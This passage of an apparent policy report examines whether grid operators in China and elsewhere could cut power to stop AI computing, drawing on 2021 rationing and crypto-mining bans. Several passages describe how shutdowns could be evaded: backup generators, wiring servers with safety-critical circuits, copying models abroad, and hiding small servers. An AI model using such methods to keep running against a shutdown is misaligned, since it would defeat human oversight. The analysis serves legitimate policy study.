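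Under the plan, customers first take turns closing or cut back at peak times, which they do themselves after receiving a message. Compulsion starts with remote load control, and if that is not enough, dispatchers cut whole lines. Customers on the rationing list should in principle have load-control equipment, and the city must be able to control at least 20 percent of maximum load this way, or about 4.8 GW.

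Guangdong's grid company sends each city a color-coded warning and a quota of grid power. Orange means same-day supply is falling short. Red means supply is still short after customers with flexible load have cut back. After a red warning, the Shenzhen power company has 30 minutes to bring the city's load within the quota, by cutting lines if necessary.

The amount of electricity would not be an obstacle. *深化算电双向协同 赋能广东智能经济提质发展* (2026), a text by Guangdong's grid company on the state news site Xinhua (新华网), reports that the province's 309 data centers used 5.97 TWh in the first half of 2026. That is an average load of about 1.4 GW, less than a third of what Shenzhen alone is supposed to be able to control remotely. A single 100 MW site would be 0.4 percent of Shenzhen's record load. A dispatch organization that can remove gigawatts in half an hour could surely cut off one such site, at least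 as far as the grid is concerned.

Shenzhen's 30-minute deadline applies to the load of the whole city, so it does not show that the city could stop a particular data center that quickly. Dispatchers may meet it by cutting whichever customers and lines are easiest to cut, and the 4.8 GW could come entirely from factories and air conditioning. The deadline is also a requirement in a plan, with no record of how often the city has met it. The quota counts only power from the grid, so a data center could satisfy it by switching to its diesel generators and keeping all its computers running.

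Without a red warning, the plan works much more slowly. Suppose the city decides at 16:00 on a Monday to put a data center on the rationing list. The power company was due to finish Tuesday's plan by 15:00 that day, so under the ordinary timetable the cut would come on Wednesday. If the site only has to reduce its load at peak hours, the cut would be partial and might not start until mid-morning, some 40 hours after the decision.

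Shenzhen's penalties are harsher than its rationing. Customers who still ignore instructions after text messages and telephone calls can lose power for 48 hours, longer than the 30 hours of fuel in the earlier hypothetical case would last without deliveries. For large industrial companies, commercial customers and others, a district team visits first, and the power company may restrict their supply only after at least two such visits have failed. A data center would probably belong to this group, so it might not lose power quickly even if it openly refused to comply.

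### Load-control equipment at data centers

China's remote load-control system has three parts: a central platform at the grid company, a device at the customer's site, and wiring from that device to the customer's own switches. Under the Measures, the grid company pays for the platform and the device, and the customer pays to modify its switches. Customers may not move or damage the wiring. The long-term goal is to connect every customer supplied at 6 or 10 kV and above. That would include practically every data center of interest, since the average data center in Guangdong draws about 4.5 MW, far more than the 220- and 380-volt lines for small customers normally carry.

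The equipment matters most for a site that shares its line with other customers, because dispatchers can cut off a site on its own line without the equipment. It can also switch off part of a site, such as some of its halls, and leave the rest on.

Installation rules suggest that whether a building has a remote switch depends on its age and status. 陕西省发展改革委's *陕西省电力负荷管理实施细则（征求意见稿）*, draft rules for the province of Shaanxi, would require every new customer at 10 kV and above to install a control device and pass a test in which the device actually trips the switch. Homes, farms, public services and "high-risk important users" would be exempt. Existing customers on the annual rationing plan would get the devices gradually. A new commercial data center in Shaanxi should therefore have a working remote switch. An older one might not, particularly if officials had treated it as protected and left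 it off the plan.

The Measures also forbid customers to connect safety-critical load, meaning equipment that could injure people or destroy property if it lost power. The Shaanxi draft therefore advises against wiring the device to the main incoming line, and it excludes lighting and elevators. The remote switch would normally cut only some of the circuits behind the main line, so the grid company would have to open its own breaker or send a crew to cut off the whole building.

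How much of a data center counts as safety-critical is open to argument. *电力用户负荷资源排查技术导则* (2025), a draft standard from the China Electrotechnical Society (中国电工技术学会), excludes a company's main production load, which in a data center is surely the servers, from the safety-critical category. Fire pumps and emergency lighting clearly are safety-critical, and an operator would probably try to add the cooling, since chips can overheat without it. The draft also classifies any circuit that carries safety-critical load as non-adjustable. If one circuit feeds both a fire pump and a row of servers, the remote switch may not be used to cut power to either. Operators could therefore protect their servers by putting them on the same circuits as safety-critical equipment, although a careful surveyor might object.

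Suppose a 20 MW site has six server halls on separate circuits and a seventh circuit for cooling and fire protection. The grid company connects the device to the six halls' circuits but not the seventh. On command, the device opens six switches, and the load on the grid falls by about 15 MW. If the switches are upstream of the batteries, the servers keep running on backup power. If they are downstream, the servers stop at once, and the generators can't power them. The draft standard has surveyors record which circuits a customer can interrupt, but it is meant to reduce the load on the grid, which switches on either side of the batteries would do. It counts a customer's emergency generators as a resource because starting them lowers demand on the grid. A government that wanted to stop AI computing would need to specify switches downstream of the backup power, which is unnecessary in a rule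 meant to manage shortages.

Official plans mention data centers mainly as voluntary participants in adjusting power use. Shanghai lists them with air conditioning, car chargers and batteries as sources for a virtual power plant, a group of customers and devices that an operator controls together as if they were one power station. The city's winter plan counted 3.5 GW of load that the grid company could reduce remotely in an emergency, about 9 percent of the city's record load, but did not state how much of it was in data centers. In Guangdong, the computing clusters in Shaoguan, Guangzhou and Zhanjiang have joined the provincial virtual power plant and can respond within minutes, according to the grid company. *迎峰度夏一线调查* (张, 2026) reports that in a 2026 test, a dispatch instruction to a Guangzhou data center moved only 1.6 kilowatts of computing load to Guizhou in about five minutes.

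Jiangsu, the province north of Shanghai, proposes faster cuts. 江苏省发展改革委's *省发展改革委关于开展负荷快速响应能力建设工作的通知（征求意见稿）*, a draft notice, would let customers sign up for cuts within 30 minutes when equipment fails or renewable output suddenly drops. It names data centers among those that may join. For customers under direct control, a command would have to reach the device within 10 seconds, and the first auction would pay them up to 15 yuan (about two dollars) for each kilowatt-hour they gave up. A participant that failed to deliver could have its load controlled remotely or its power cut by a crew on site. Any data center that joined under direct control would have a fast, tested switch, but the customer chooses how much load to offer. An operator with a 30 MW load might offer only the 2 MW it uses for work that can be postponed.

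None of these documents gives the number of data centers with load-control equipment, and the central government does not seem to have published one. The best guess is that coverage is high at new commercial sites in provinces with rules like Shaanxi's, patchy at older ones, and often limited to part of a site's load. The grid companies know which of their customers have the equipment, but an official in Beijing would have to get a list from them, either beforehand or during the emergency.

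## What China's 2021 power rationing showed

In September 2021, officials in about two-thirds of China's provinces rationed electricity under rules that the 2023 Measures later replaced. Peng and Dong (2021), in *Tight coal supply and climate-related control result in wide-spread power outages*, counted 22 affected provinces by 28 September. Goldman Sachs estimated that the cuts affected 44 percent of the country's industrial activity, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 30 September 2021* (2021).

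Some of these provinces were short of electricity. Others cut supply to industry because they were about to miss their energy-use targets, whether or not the grid was short. These target-driven cuts are the closer precedent for stopping AI computing, which a government might want to do when the grid has plenty of power.

### Coal shortages and controlled prices

Coal-fired plants produced nearly 70 percent of China's electricity. The market set the price of coal, but the state kept the price of electricity close to a fixed benchmark. By September, coal cost three times as much as a year earlier, Peng and Dong report. They blame the increase on stricter safety inspections, an anti-corruption campaign in Inner Mongolia, a ban on mining above approved capacity, and the loss of imports from Australia and elsewhere. Electricity consumption also grew faster than generation in the first eight months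 of the year, rising 13.8 percent compared with 11.3 percent, according to S&P Global (2021).

*Guangdong's Factories Face Longer Power Cuts Amid Coal Shortage* (Lin, 2021) reports that generating a kilowatt-hour in Guangdong cost almost 0.60 yuan, while the base tariff was just over 0.40. At those prices, a 500 MW unit at full output lost nearly 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) an hour. An insider at Guangdong's grid company said a typical plant with two such units had one idle and the other running at half capacity. State ownership of the grid didn't help much, because dispatchers can only distribute the power that plants generate.

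### Cuts to meet energy targets

China's "dual control" policy set each province a cap on total energy use and a target for reducing energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output. Such targets can lead to sudden cuts late in the year. For example, a hypothetical province with an annual cap of 300 units of energy might use 215 by the end of August, or about 27 a month. It would have 85 left for the last four months, about 21 a month, so it would have to cut its energy use by about a fifth almost at once.

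In August the NDRC published a list of provinces that were behind on their energy targets. Nine, including Jiangsu and Guangdong, got the highest-level red warning because their energy intensity had risen, and ten more, including Zhejiang and Liaoning, got a second-level warning, according to Caixin's *How China Stumbled Into a Giant Energy Shortage* (2021). The Business Post's *Flexible energy governance is key to China's decarbonisation efforts* (2021) reports that in September the Communist Party's disciplinary commission also issued instructions to push local governments on decarbonization.

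Provinces then started ordering factories to stop. A steel mill in Jiangsu had to suspend operations for more than two weeks from 11 September. On 21 September Zhejiang ordered 161 textile and dyeing businesses to halt production immediately until the end of the month. Some had cloth in the dye vats, and a local industry expert told Caixin it would go to waste. An aluminum producer in Yunnan expected the province's energy controls to reduce its output significantly for the rest of the year, according to Bloomberg's *China's power cuts widen amid shortages and climate push* (2021). Shi Xunpeng, an energy researcher in Sydney, told Carbon Brief that local governments rushing to meet targets enforced rationing even when there was no power shortage.

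Carbon Brief summarizes how Chinese news outlets divided the main provinces by cause:

| Provinces | Main cause | What customers experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Yunnan | energy targets | orders to halt or reduce production |
| Guangdong, Hunan, Anhui | too little electricity | factories moved to off-peak hours, and in Guangdong often closed for days |
| Liaoning, Jilin, Heilongjiang | too little electricity | limits on industry, then sudden cuts to homes |

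The two causes overlapped in Guangdong, where officials had both a red warning and a real shortage as reasons to restrict factories.

Nationally, coal shortages were probably a bigger cause of the cuts than the energy targets. Peng and Dong found that 12 of the 22 provinces named coal shortages as the key reason for their cuts. David Fishman, an energy consultant, told Fortune (2021) that the energy targets were secondary. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Will China's power crunch shift its climate policy* (2022) concludes that the targets were not the main cause in every province.

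### Factory schedules in Guangdong

Guangdong rationed electricity on 66 days in 2021, during its worst power crunch in a decade, according to Caixin's *Guangdong Power Rationing Totaled 66 Days in 2021* (2022). The province's load broke its record seven times that year and peaked at 141 GW in September, 11 percent above the year before.

Hot weather explains much of the timing. September temperatures were 3 to 4 degrees Celsius higher than in earlier years, and the provincial government calculated that each degree added 2 to 3 GW of load, which implies 6 to 12 GW of extra load. China Southern Power Grid put the shortfall at 7 GW, about 5 percent of the peak, while Caixin reported 10 percent. The two percentages may describe different days or count the shortfall differently.

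In May and June, factories in the manufacturing city of Dongguan had lost power one or two days a week. In September the local supplier told them by text message that it would cut off ordinary factories for four days that week and energy-intensive ones for five. Caixin's *Power Supply Squeeze Leads Several Chinese Provinces to Impose Restrictions* (2021) reports that Shenzhen also told factories to close four days a week, and that some in Shantou had to close for a whole week. Caixin puts Shenzhen's shortfall at 2.8 million kilowatt-hours, but the unit should probably be kilowatts, which would make it 2.8 GW. For a shortfall of that size, the city's 2026 plan would close factories for up to three days.

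These schedules show that a Chinese city can quickly make thousands of customers use less electricity. They worked partly because factory owners had little to gain from resisting a measure that applied to all their neighbors and would end within weeks. An AI company that had to stop a valuable training run while its competitors carried on would have more reason to resist.

### Blackouts in the northeast

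Liaoning rationed power to industrial users for nearly two weeks before making emergency cuts that also affected homes. Peng and Dong trace the start of the rationing to an abrupt fall in electricity imports from Inner Mongolia, which was short of power itself. The province went through three rounds of rationing from 23 to 25 September. Supply still fell short, so the grid company cut power to keep the grid from collapsing, according to state media reports cited by S&P Global. The emergency cuts took place in 14 cities.

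Many residents had no warning. Several people in Shenyang, the capital of Liaoning, told Caixin that their electricity went off for several hours on the evening of 23 September. One, who was pregnant, had to climb 24 floors to get home. Jilin restricted power in parts of nine urban districts the same day. A resident of Jixi, in Heilongjiang, did get notice of a seven-hour outage that night.

Provincial officials blamed a drop in wind power. Peng and Dong doubt this, since wind supplied less than 8 percent of Liaoning's electricity and grid planners rarely count on it. An employee at a Liaoning power plant told Caixin that low output had made it impossible to hold the required frequency. Low frequency can damage equipment and, if it keeps falling, bring down the whole grid, so dispatchers had no time to give notice.

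Rationing power to industry in Liaoning reduced demand too little and too slowly to close the gap with supply. Load shedding closed the gap quickly, but it also cut power to homes, which rationing plans are supposed to protect.

State ownership had limits here as well. The Business Standard's *China power crunch spreads, shutting factories and dimming growth outlook* reports that State Grid promised in the last week of September to ensure basic supply and avoid cuts. A few days later, State Grid projected that Liaoning could be short by as much as 5.39 GW, or 15 percent of the previous winter's peak demand, and local authorities warned of more temporary cuts.

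### How Beijing lost control of the cuts

Beijing had asked for much of the rationing, though it got more than it wanted. The NDRC's notice of 17 August pressed provinces to curb energy use. On 16 September the NDRC issued a new scheme that promised more flexibility, including an exemption from the cap on total energy use for regions that met a stricter intensity target. The scheme also gave energy targets more weight in the assessment of provincial officials, which could affect their careers. Governors could have read it as easing the pressure to cut energy use or as increasing the pressure on them personally. Zhejiang issued its order to the textile companies five days after the scheme.

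On 8 October the State Council ordered more coal production and a reform of electricity prices. South China Morning Post's *China power crisis* reports that the next day Premier Li Keqiang told a meeting of the National Energy Commission that provinces "must not jump the gun". Li criticized one-size-fits-all power restrictions and "campaign-like carbon reductions", and told provinces to correct them. Zhejiang's order, issued 18 days before the meeting, had already expired.

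*How power shortages might 'accelerate' China's climate action* (You, 2021) quotes several experts on what went wrong. Fishman thought Beijing had in effect admitted to mismanaging dual control. Yang Muyi of the think tank Ember said China relies mainly on mandatory targets, which mobilize resources well but can be too inflexible. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *China's power crisis* attributes the crisis mainly to mixed signals from the central government and distorted prices.

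This suggests that Beijing would have trouble stopping AI computing through a general instruction. If it told provinces to "strictly limit dangerous computing" and graded governors on the result, one province might cut off all its data centers while another protected a favored local company. Provinces that overreacted would also cut off cloud services that banks and hospitals use. An order that named the sites would leave much less to interpretation. Zhejiang's order to 161 businesses shows that a province can handle a list of that length, and a list of Guangdong's 309 data centers would be only about twice as long.

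The cuts also came long after the first warning. Jiangsu's steel mill stopped 25 days after the NDRC's August notice, and Zhejiang's textile plants stopped after 35 days. These delays suggest that political pressure alone is far too slow for an emergency. They are weak evidence of how fast a province would carry out a direct order, because the notice set no deadline for a shutdown.

### What the 2023 rules forbid

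The Measures that the NDRC (国家发展改革委) issued in 2023 directly address cuts like those of 2021. They forbid officials to use assessments of national or local energy-saving targets as grounds for imposing undifferentiated rationing on customers. Officials who break the rules must correct their conduct and, in serious cases, face disciplinary penalties.

The 2021 crisis was one of several reasons for the new rules. In an explanatory note on the draft, published by Xinhuanet, the NDRC cited rising peak demand in summer and winter, more extreme weather and the growing share of wind and solar power.

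The ban applies only to "undifferentiated" rationing, which leaves provinces some room. A city may not cut power to all its factories by a fifth to improve its energy statistics. But an official could argue that Zhejiang's order was differentiated, because it covered 161 businesses in energy-hungry industries. It also ordered them to stop production, and the ban mentions only rationing. A province might still be able to close energy-intensive businesses under other legal powers without cutting off their electricity.

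The ban makes it harder to use energy targets as a pretext for shutting down AI data centers. In 2021 a province could have cited its targets, and few people would have asked whether the grid was short of power. Today an official who cited them to shut down all data centers would risk a penalty. Singling out an inefficient data center would be less risky, but the official would still need an actual shortage.

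Local plans have also become more cautious. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于印发《2021 年四季度及迎峰度冬上海市有序用电方案》的通知* (2021), the city's rationing plan for the following winter, barred the grid company from cutting off residents and allowed it to ration only companies with high energy use and high emissions. A data center would have been safe unless officials put it in that category. Shenzhen's 2026 plan, from 深圳市发展改革委, allows officials to cut whole power lines only as a last resort.

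Beijing also tried to remove the original cause of the shortages. From 15 October 2021 it let the price of coal-fired electricity rise up to 20 percent above the benchmark, and it removed the cap for energy-intensive users. A 20 percent increase would have raised the price for the Guangdong plants to about 0.48 yuan per kilowatt-hour, still well below their September costs, so the reform also depended on cheaper coal.

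### Data centers during the rationing

Records of what happened to data centers in 2021 are sparse. The most useful evidence comes from three companies that rent out data-center space and discussed the power cuts with investors that November.

GDS Holdings (2021) spent 19 million yuan on backup power in the third quarter, at about three times the price of grid power. It attributed the cost to a period of limited grid supply but did not name the sites or say who had ordered the reductions. VNET's chief financial officer said that data centers in affected areas had to burn diesel, and that the impact varied greatly between regions and even between sites. VNET described the effect on its business as limited but gave no figure. Chindata's managers said in the *CD Q3 2021 Earnings Call* that the impact was "next to zero" and credited their choice of regions with abundant energy.

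GDS's generators supplied about 1 percent of its electricity that quarter, by a rough estimate from the company's figures, enough to run all its sites for 20 hours. If all of that power went to sites with a tenth of its capacity, those sites ran on generators for about 200 hours. Grid power in the biggest cities cost about 0.65 yuan per kilowatt-hour and backup power about three times as much, or 1.95 yuan, so 19 million yuan paid for about 9.7 gigawatt-hours. GDS said a purchase of green certificates covered more than seven years of its consumption, which implies that it was using roughly 4,300 gigawatt-hours a year.

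Officials did not exempt every data center. It is unclear whether grid companies disconnected some sites or only asked them to draw less power. If they only asked, operators may have chosen to run diesel generators rather than slow their customers' servers. Either way, the generators reduced demand on the grid while keeping the servers running.

The three companies had reason to reassure investors, so they may have played down the disruption. Their accounts also don't cover the data centers that telecommunications companies and large internet firms run for themselves, and they don't address AI specifically. Still, GDS reported a specific sum for the cost of its backup power, and its chief executive acknowledged that the energy shortage had led many customers to delay moving in.

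Sichuan's industrial shutdown in August 2022 was broader than most of the 2021 cuts. To keep electricity available for homes during a heat wave, the provincial economic department and State Grid's Sichuan company told all industrial power users in 19 of the province's cities and prefectures to stop production for six days, as China Daily's *Sichuan cuts industrial power to support residents* (2022) reports. Only Panzhihua and the Liangshan prefecture were exempt. The shutdown began the same day the notice was issued.

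The affected area included Chengdu, one of the two cities in the Chengdu-Chongqing computing hub. China Daily's account doesn't mention data centers, and a grid company might classify one as an industrial or a commercial user. The order to industrial users therefore doesn't show whether Chengdu's data centers had to stop, reduced their load, switched to generators or carried on as usual.

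## When states cut power to cryptocurrency mines

In 2021 and 2022, authorities in China, Iran and Kazakhstan cut off electricity to cryptocurrency mines. These cutoffs are the nearest precedent for switching off AI data centers. Outsiders could measure the results by using public data from the Bitcoin network to estimate how much mining was happening worldwide.

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that guess numbers until one guess meets a condition that the network sets. The winner adds a block of transactions to the public record and receives new bitcoins. The network's computing rate, which miners call the hash rate, is the number of guesses that all the machines together make per second. The usual unit is the exahash per second (EH/s), or a billion billion guesses per second. Analysts estimate the rate from the time between blocks:

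$$\text{computing rate} \approx \frac{\text{difficulty} \times 2^{32}}{\text{average seconds per block}}$$

The difficulty is a public number, and the network resets it about every two weeks so that blocks again take ten minutes on average. If half the machines stop, blocks come every 20 minutes until the next reset, and the estimated computing rate halves. The time between blocks also varies by chance, so an estimate from one day's blocks (about 144) is typically off by about 8 percent, and one from a week's blocks by about 3 percent. The computing rate doesn't show which country the machines are in.

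### China's orders in 2021

Inner Mongolia's government acted against cryptocurrency mines before China's central government did. On 9 March 2021 it ordered all mines to close by the end of April as part of a plan to meet its energy targets, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021).

The central government followed on 21 May, when a State Council committee on financial stability, chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He, called for action against bitcoin mining and trading. The call takes up half a sentence in the official summary, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), as part of a long list that also covers small banks and the exchange rate. The summary gives no deadline and doesn't mention electricity, so the provinces had to work out for themselves what to do.

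| Region | Date of order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 9 March | end of April |
| Changji prefecture, Xinjiang | 9 June | 2 p.m. the same day |
| Sichuan | 18 June | 20 June for 26 named sites; immediately for any others found |

Qinghai also ordered its mines to close on 9 June, but it had only 0.26 percent of the network's computing rate in 2020, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021). Changji's order mattered far more because it covered the Zhundong industrial park, where coal plants supplied some of the largest mines in the country. The prefecture cited national rules on reviewing the energy efficiency of investment projects. Miners in Xinjiang with a combined load of 1.9 GW reportedly shut down, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge*. That is more than the IT power of Colossus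 2, the largest AI data center today.

Sichuan's order is the best documented, and CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown* translates it in full. Earlier in June, the province's energy bureau called in the state-owned power companies to find out how many mines they supplied. State Grid's Sichuan branch then identified 26 companies as likely mines. The order of 18 June gave local governments and the power companies two days to close them. Power companies also had to check their other customers, immediately cut off any mine they found, and report by 25 June. The provincial branch of the NDRC tracked the sites' electricity use and reported on it daily.

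A Caixin reporter was at one of the 26 sites, a mine with 80,000 machines in Heishui county. Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) reports that the mine shut down at 9 p.m. on 19 June, a day after the notice and a day before the deadline. Its 2,000 fans went quiet one by one, which seems more like staff turning off equipment than a grid dispatcher cutting the power. The shutdown is therefore good evidence of how quickly a Chinese order can be carried out, but weaker evidence that power can be cut remotely.

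The political decisions took longer than the shutdowns. Changji issued its order 19 days after the committee's statement and Sichuan 28 days after, similar to the delays before the energy-target cuts later that year. Once an order included names and a deadline, carrying it out took between a few hours and two days.

The Sichuan notice did not cite a power shortage. State Grid had briefly capped miners' power in May, when hot weather and low rainfall caused a shortage, according to The Block's *Bitcoin hash rate drops as Sichuan miners face short-term power cap*. But the June order closed the mines permanently at the start of the rainy season, when Sichuan usually has more hydropower than it can use. Chinese power companies will evidently help shut down a class of customers for policy reasons alone.

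Sichuan's authorities could most easily cut power to the mines that had cooperated with them. Most of the 26 sites were in zones that the province had set up to use surplus hydropower. They had registered with the government and paid extra for a stable supply from the state grid, and The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* suggests that this may be why they lost power first. Many other mines bought power directly from small hydroelectric plants, where State Grid could not see them. Officials in neighboring Yunnan were trying to move such mines onto the state grid, and Fortune (2021) noted that this would make it possible to cut them off later.

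In draft measures of 25 May, translated in The Block's *China's Inner Mongolia set to impose eight measures on crypto mining ban*, Inner Mongolia threatened criminal prosecution for anyone who supplied mines privately without approval. Data centers that hosted miners would face closer supervision, and telecommunications companies involved in mining would lose their licenses. The region also set up a platform for the public to report mines, according to Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021).

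### The fall and recovery of the computing rate

The network's weekly average was about 150 EH/s on 9 June and 127 EH/s just before Sichuan's order. The one-day figure on 19 June was 111 EH/s. Luck alone could nearly explain that last drop, but data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing and share the rewards, make it more likely that the drop was real. The Block reported that one Sichuan company's pool lost 46 percent of its computing rate in 24 hours, and that three of the five largest pools, all Chinese, had fallen 10 to 22 percent since 18 June.

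The network's computing rate reached its low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). This was 62 percent below the level of 9 June, although China had only about 45 percent of the world's mining that spring. Part of the difference is probably chance, since a one-day estimate is especially unreliable when few blocks appear. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) estimates from the computing rates that the ban affected 51 percent of the network. By any of these figures, most of China's mining stopped in June.

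The world total then recovered in about six months, returning to 193.64 EH/s on 21 December and reaching a record 248.11 EH/s in February 2022. Bitcoin's rules encourage such recoveries, as *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains. The network pays out a nearly fixed number of new coins, about 900 a day in 2021, however many machines compete for them. At 150 EH/s, each exahash per second earned about 6 bitcoins a day. If half the machines left, each remaining exahash per second would earn about 12 a day once the difficulty reset, a strong incentive to plug in more machines elsewhere.

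Many of those machines came from China. Villagers in Heishui were loading machines onto a truck on 21 June, two days after the mine closed. The mine's owner already had teams looking for sites in North America and Kazakhstan. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of mining machines crossing the border and Kazakh companies getting a flood of calls from owners who wanted space. By August, Kazakhstan had 18 percent of the world's mining and the United States had 35 percent.

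### How much mining stayed in China

Cambridge's country figures come from a few large pools, which locate their miners by internet address and pass on only the totals for each country. According to the Cambridge centre's methodology, the sample covers 32 to 38 percent of the network, and the centre assumes that the rest is distributed in the same way. A miner who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay abroad appears to be in the wrong country. The figures placed about 2 percent of the world's mining in Ireland, although the centre knows of no significant mines there.

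According to these data, China's mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30.47 EH/s in September, 22 percent of the world total. The centre doubts that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. It thinks many kept mining through the summer, hiding their location with foreign relays, then grew more confident and switched to Chinese relays.

The centre's own numbers support this. Its national figures imply that the world total rose by 16 EH/s, from about 121 EH/s in August to 137 EH/s in September. Unless miners elsewhere switched off a lot of machines that month, at least 14 of China's 30 EH/s must already have been running in August and counted under other countries. Some of those machines may have been off in June, when the world total was at its lowest, and quietly restarted after a few weeks.

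In January 2022, China had 21 percent of the global Bitcoin hash rate, or about 40 EH/s, compared with roughly 68 EH/s (45 percent of 150) before the ban. The share of China's pre-ban mining that was cut off had therefore fallen from nearly 100 percent to about 40 percent in seven months. This estimate is rough because some of the 40 EH/s may have come from new machines.

Some of the hidden mines were on state property. That autumn, investigators in Zhejiang and Jiangsu found hundreds of miners using the electricity of public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). Bloomberg's *China warns state firms on crypto mining, mulls punitive steps* (2021) reports that others posed as data research or storage companies. The Communist Party expelled a former official in Jiangxi province, partly for supporting mining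 companies. In September the NDRC had made the ban on new mining projects part of how it assessed local governments, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Mining continued despite these measures. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates that China has 12.2 percent of the world's mining, or 115 EH/s. That hashrate is well above China's level before the ban, although newer machines make many more guesses per kilowatt-hour.

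A more recent crackdown shows how easily people misread the computing rate. The rate fell sharply in December 2025 during inspections in Xinjiang, and Harper (2025) reported in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* that about 100 EH/s was going offline there. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) compared mining pools and found that two in North America had lost about 200 EH/s while a cold snap was forcing American miners to cut their power use. Within days the total rate was only about 20 EH/s below its earlier level. Some Xinjiang miners may have switched off for a weekend and come back, but the lasting loss was probably about a fifth of what Harper reported.

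### Kazakhstan and Iran

Kazakhstan's grid soon struggled with the influx of miners. On Friday, 21 January 2022, the state-run transmission operator, KEGOC, sent a memo announcing that miners would have no electricity from Monday, 24 January, until the end of the month. CoinDesk saw the memo and reported it in *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022), and a KEGOC spokeswoman confirmed the cutoff to Bloomberg, in *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region*. But the president of the miners' trade association said that KEGOC had stopped supplying them as early as 17 January, four days before the memo, according to Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid*.

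The cutoff was a response to a real shortage, but it did not prevent a blackout across southern Kazakhstan and two neighboring countries on 25 January. Allcom's *Kazakhstan Shuts Down Crypto Mining Farms Till February*, which relies on local media, reports that all 69 registered mining companies received notice. What happened to unregistered mines is less clear. Cambridge's data put Kazakh mining at 27.31 EH/s in October and 24.79 EH/s in January. If all of October's machines had stopped for the last eight days of January, the month's average would have been about 20 EH/s, and an internet shutdown that had already stopped mining for a week would have lowered it further. Unregistered miners may have stayed connected, though capacity may also have grown since October.

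Illegal mining was a much bigger problem in Iran. On 26 May 2021, after blackouts in major cities, President Hassan Rouhani banned all cryptocurrency mining with immediate effect until 22 September, as Sykes (2021) reports in *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts*. Rouhani blamed the blackouts mainly on drought but said that mining was drawing more than 2 GW and that 85 percent of it was unlicensed. Armradio's *Iran bans cryptocurrency mining for four months after blackouts*, citing the BBC, reports that the licensed mines had already shut down voluntarily and that unlicensed mines used six to seven times as much power. By that ratio, the licensed mines accounted for less than 300 MW of the 2 GW. The ban was aimed at the unlicensed mines, which the grid company would first have to find.

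Iran apparently found only some of the illegal mines. Cambridge's data still show 3.75 EH/s in the country in August, three months into the ban. Before the ban, Iran's estimated 4.5 percent share of global mining would have been just under 7 EH/s. More than half of the mining therefore seems to have continued, and the true share may be higher because illegal miners had reason to hide their location. Philpot puts Iranian mining at about 9 EH/s in early 2026. It fell to about 2 EH/s only after American and Israeli strikes damaged the country's energy infrastructure.

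### Mines and AI data centers

A mine stops as soon as it loses grid power. Miners choose their sites for cheap electricity, so they have little reason to run on diesel power at about three times the grid price. A mine that stops also loses only income, because it has no unfinished work to save. An AI data center with batteries and generators could keep running past the deadline of an order like Sichuan's. AI sites are also less able to shut down at short notice, even when their operators want to. Ethan Vera of Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, told Philpot that mines can power down instantly and that the AI capacity replacing them can't yet do so.

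Moving an AI data center is also much harder than moving a mine. Each mining machine works alone and needs only a power socket, some cooling air and a modest internet connection, so miners can set up in a warehouse in Kazakhstan. The owner of a large cluster of AI chips could truck them elsewhere too, but might wait a year or more for a building with enough power and cooling. However, an AI company can copy a model to a data center abroad without moving any chips, whereas miners had to move their hardware to keep earning. A power cut would therefore probably keep AI hardware idle for longer than China's ban kept mining machines idle, but it might not interrupt use of the model at all.

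Shutting down miners was politically easy. The NDRC's September 2021 notice described mining as energy-hungry and of little use to the economy. The Chinese government counts large AI clusters as new-infrastructure projects, so a province would be much more reluctant to shut one down. But political favor can disappear quickly. Feng and Borak report in the South China Morning Post that Sichuan's miners went from model electricity users to pariahs within a year. If Beijing saw a particular AI system as a threat, a data center's official status might protect it no better than registration protected the mines.

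The largest AI sites are far easier to find than mines were, because they are too big to hide from satellites and a grid company has to plan for a load of hundreds of megawatts years in advance. Nobody could scatter a frontier training run across hundreds of small sites, as miners did with their machines. A finished model is easier to hide, because a server with eight H100 chips can run some models on its own and draws about 10 kilowatts, no more than a few mining machines. An operator who wanted to keep a banned model running could spread such servers across many ordinary buildings or rent them in data centers that mostly do other work.

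Officials would also have more trouble checking whether a cut had worked. AI has no public computing rate, so nobody could see the worldwide total fall by half and then recover, as they could with cryptocurrency mining. Inspectors could monitor the power draw of known sites, as Sichuan did daily in June 2021, but this would not cover servers they had not found.

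## Ireland's restrictions on new data-center connections

Ireland has mostly tried to limit data centers before they connect to the grid, whereas China, Iran and Kazakhstan cut off machines that were already running. Its aim is to prevent electricity shortages, and its rules apply equally to data centers full of web servers and those full of AI chips.

Data centers used 5 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024, according to the country's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). A parliamentary committee heard in September 2026 that the share could reach about 35 percent by 2035 (The Irish Times, *New data centres designed for AI*, 2026).

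### The regulator and the two grid operators

The Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) sets the conditions for connecting to the grid. EirGrid, the transmission operator, applies them to large sites, and ESB Networks, the distribution operator, applies them to smaller ones. The state owns EirGrid and nearly all of ESB, the parent company of ESB Networks.

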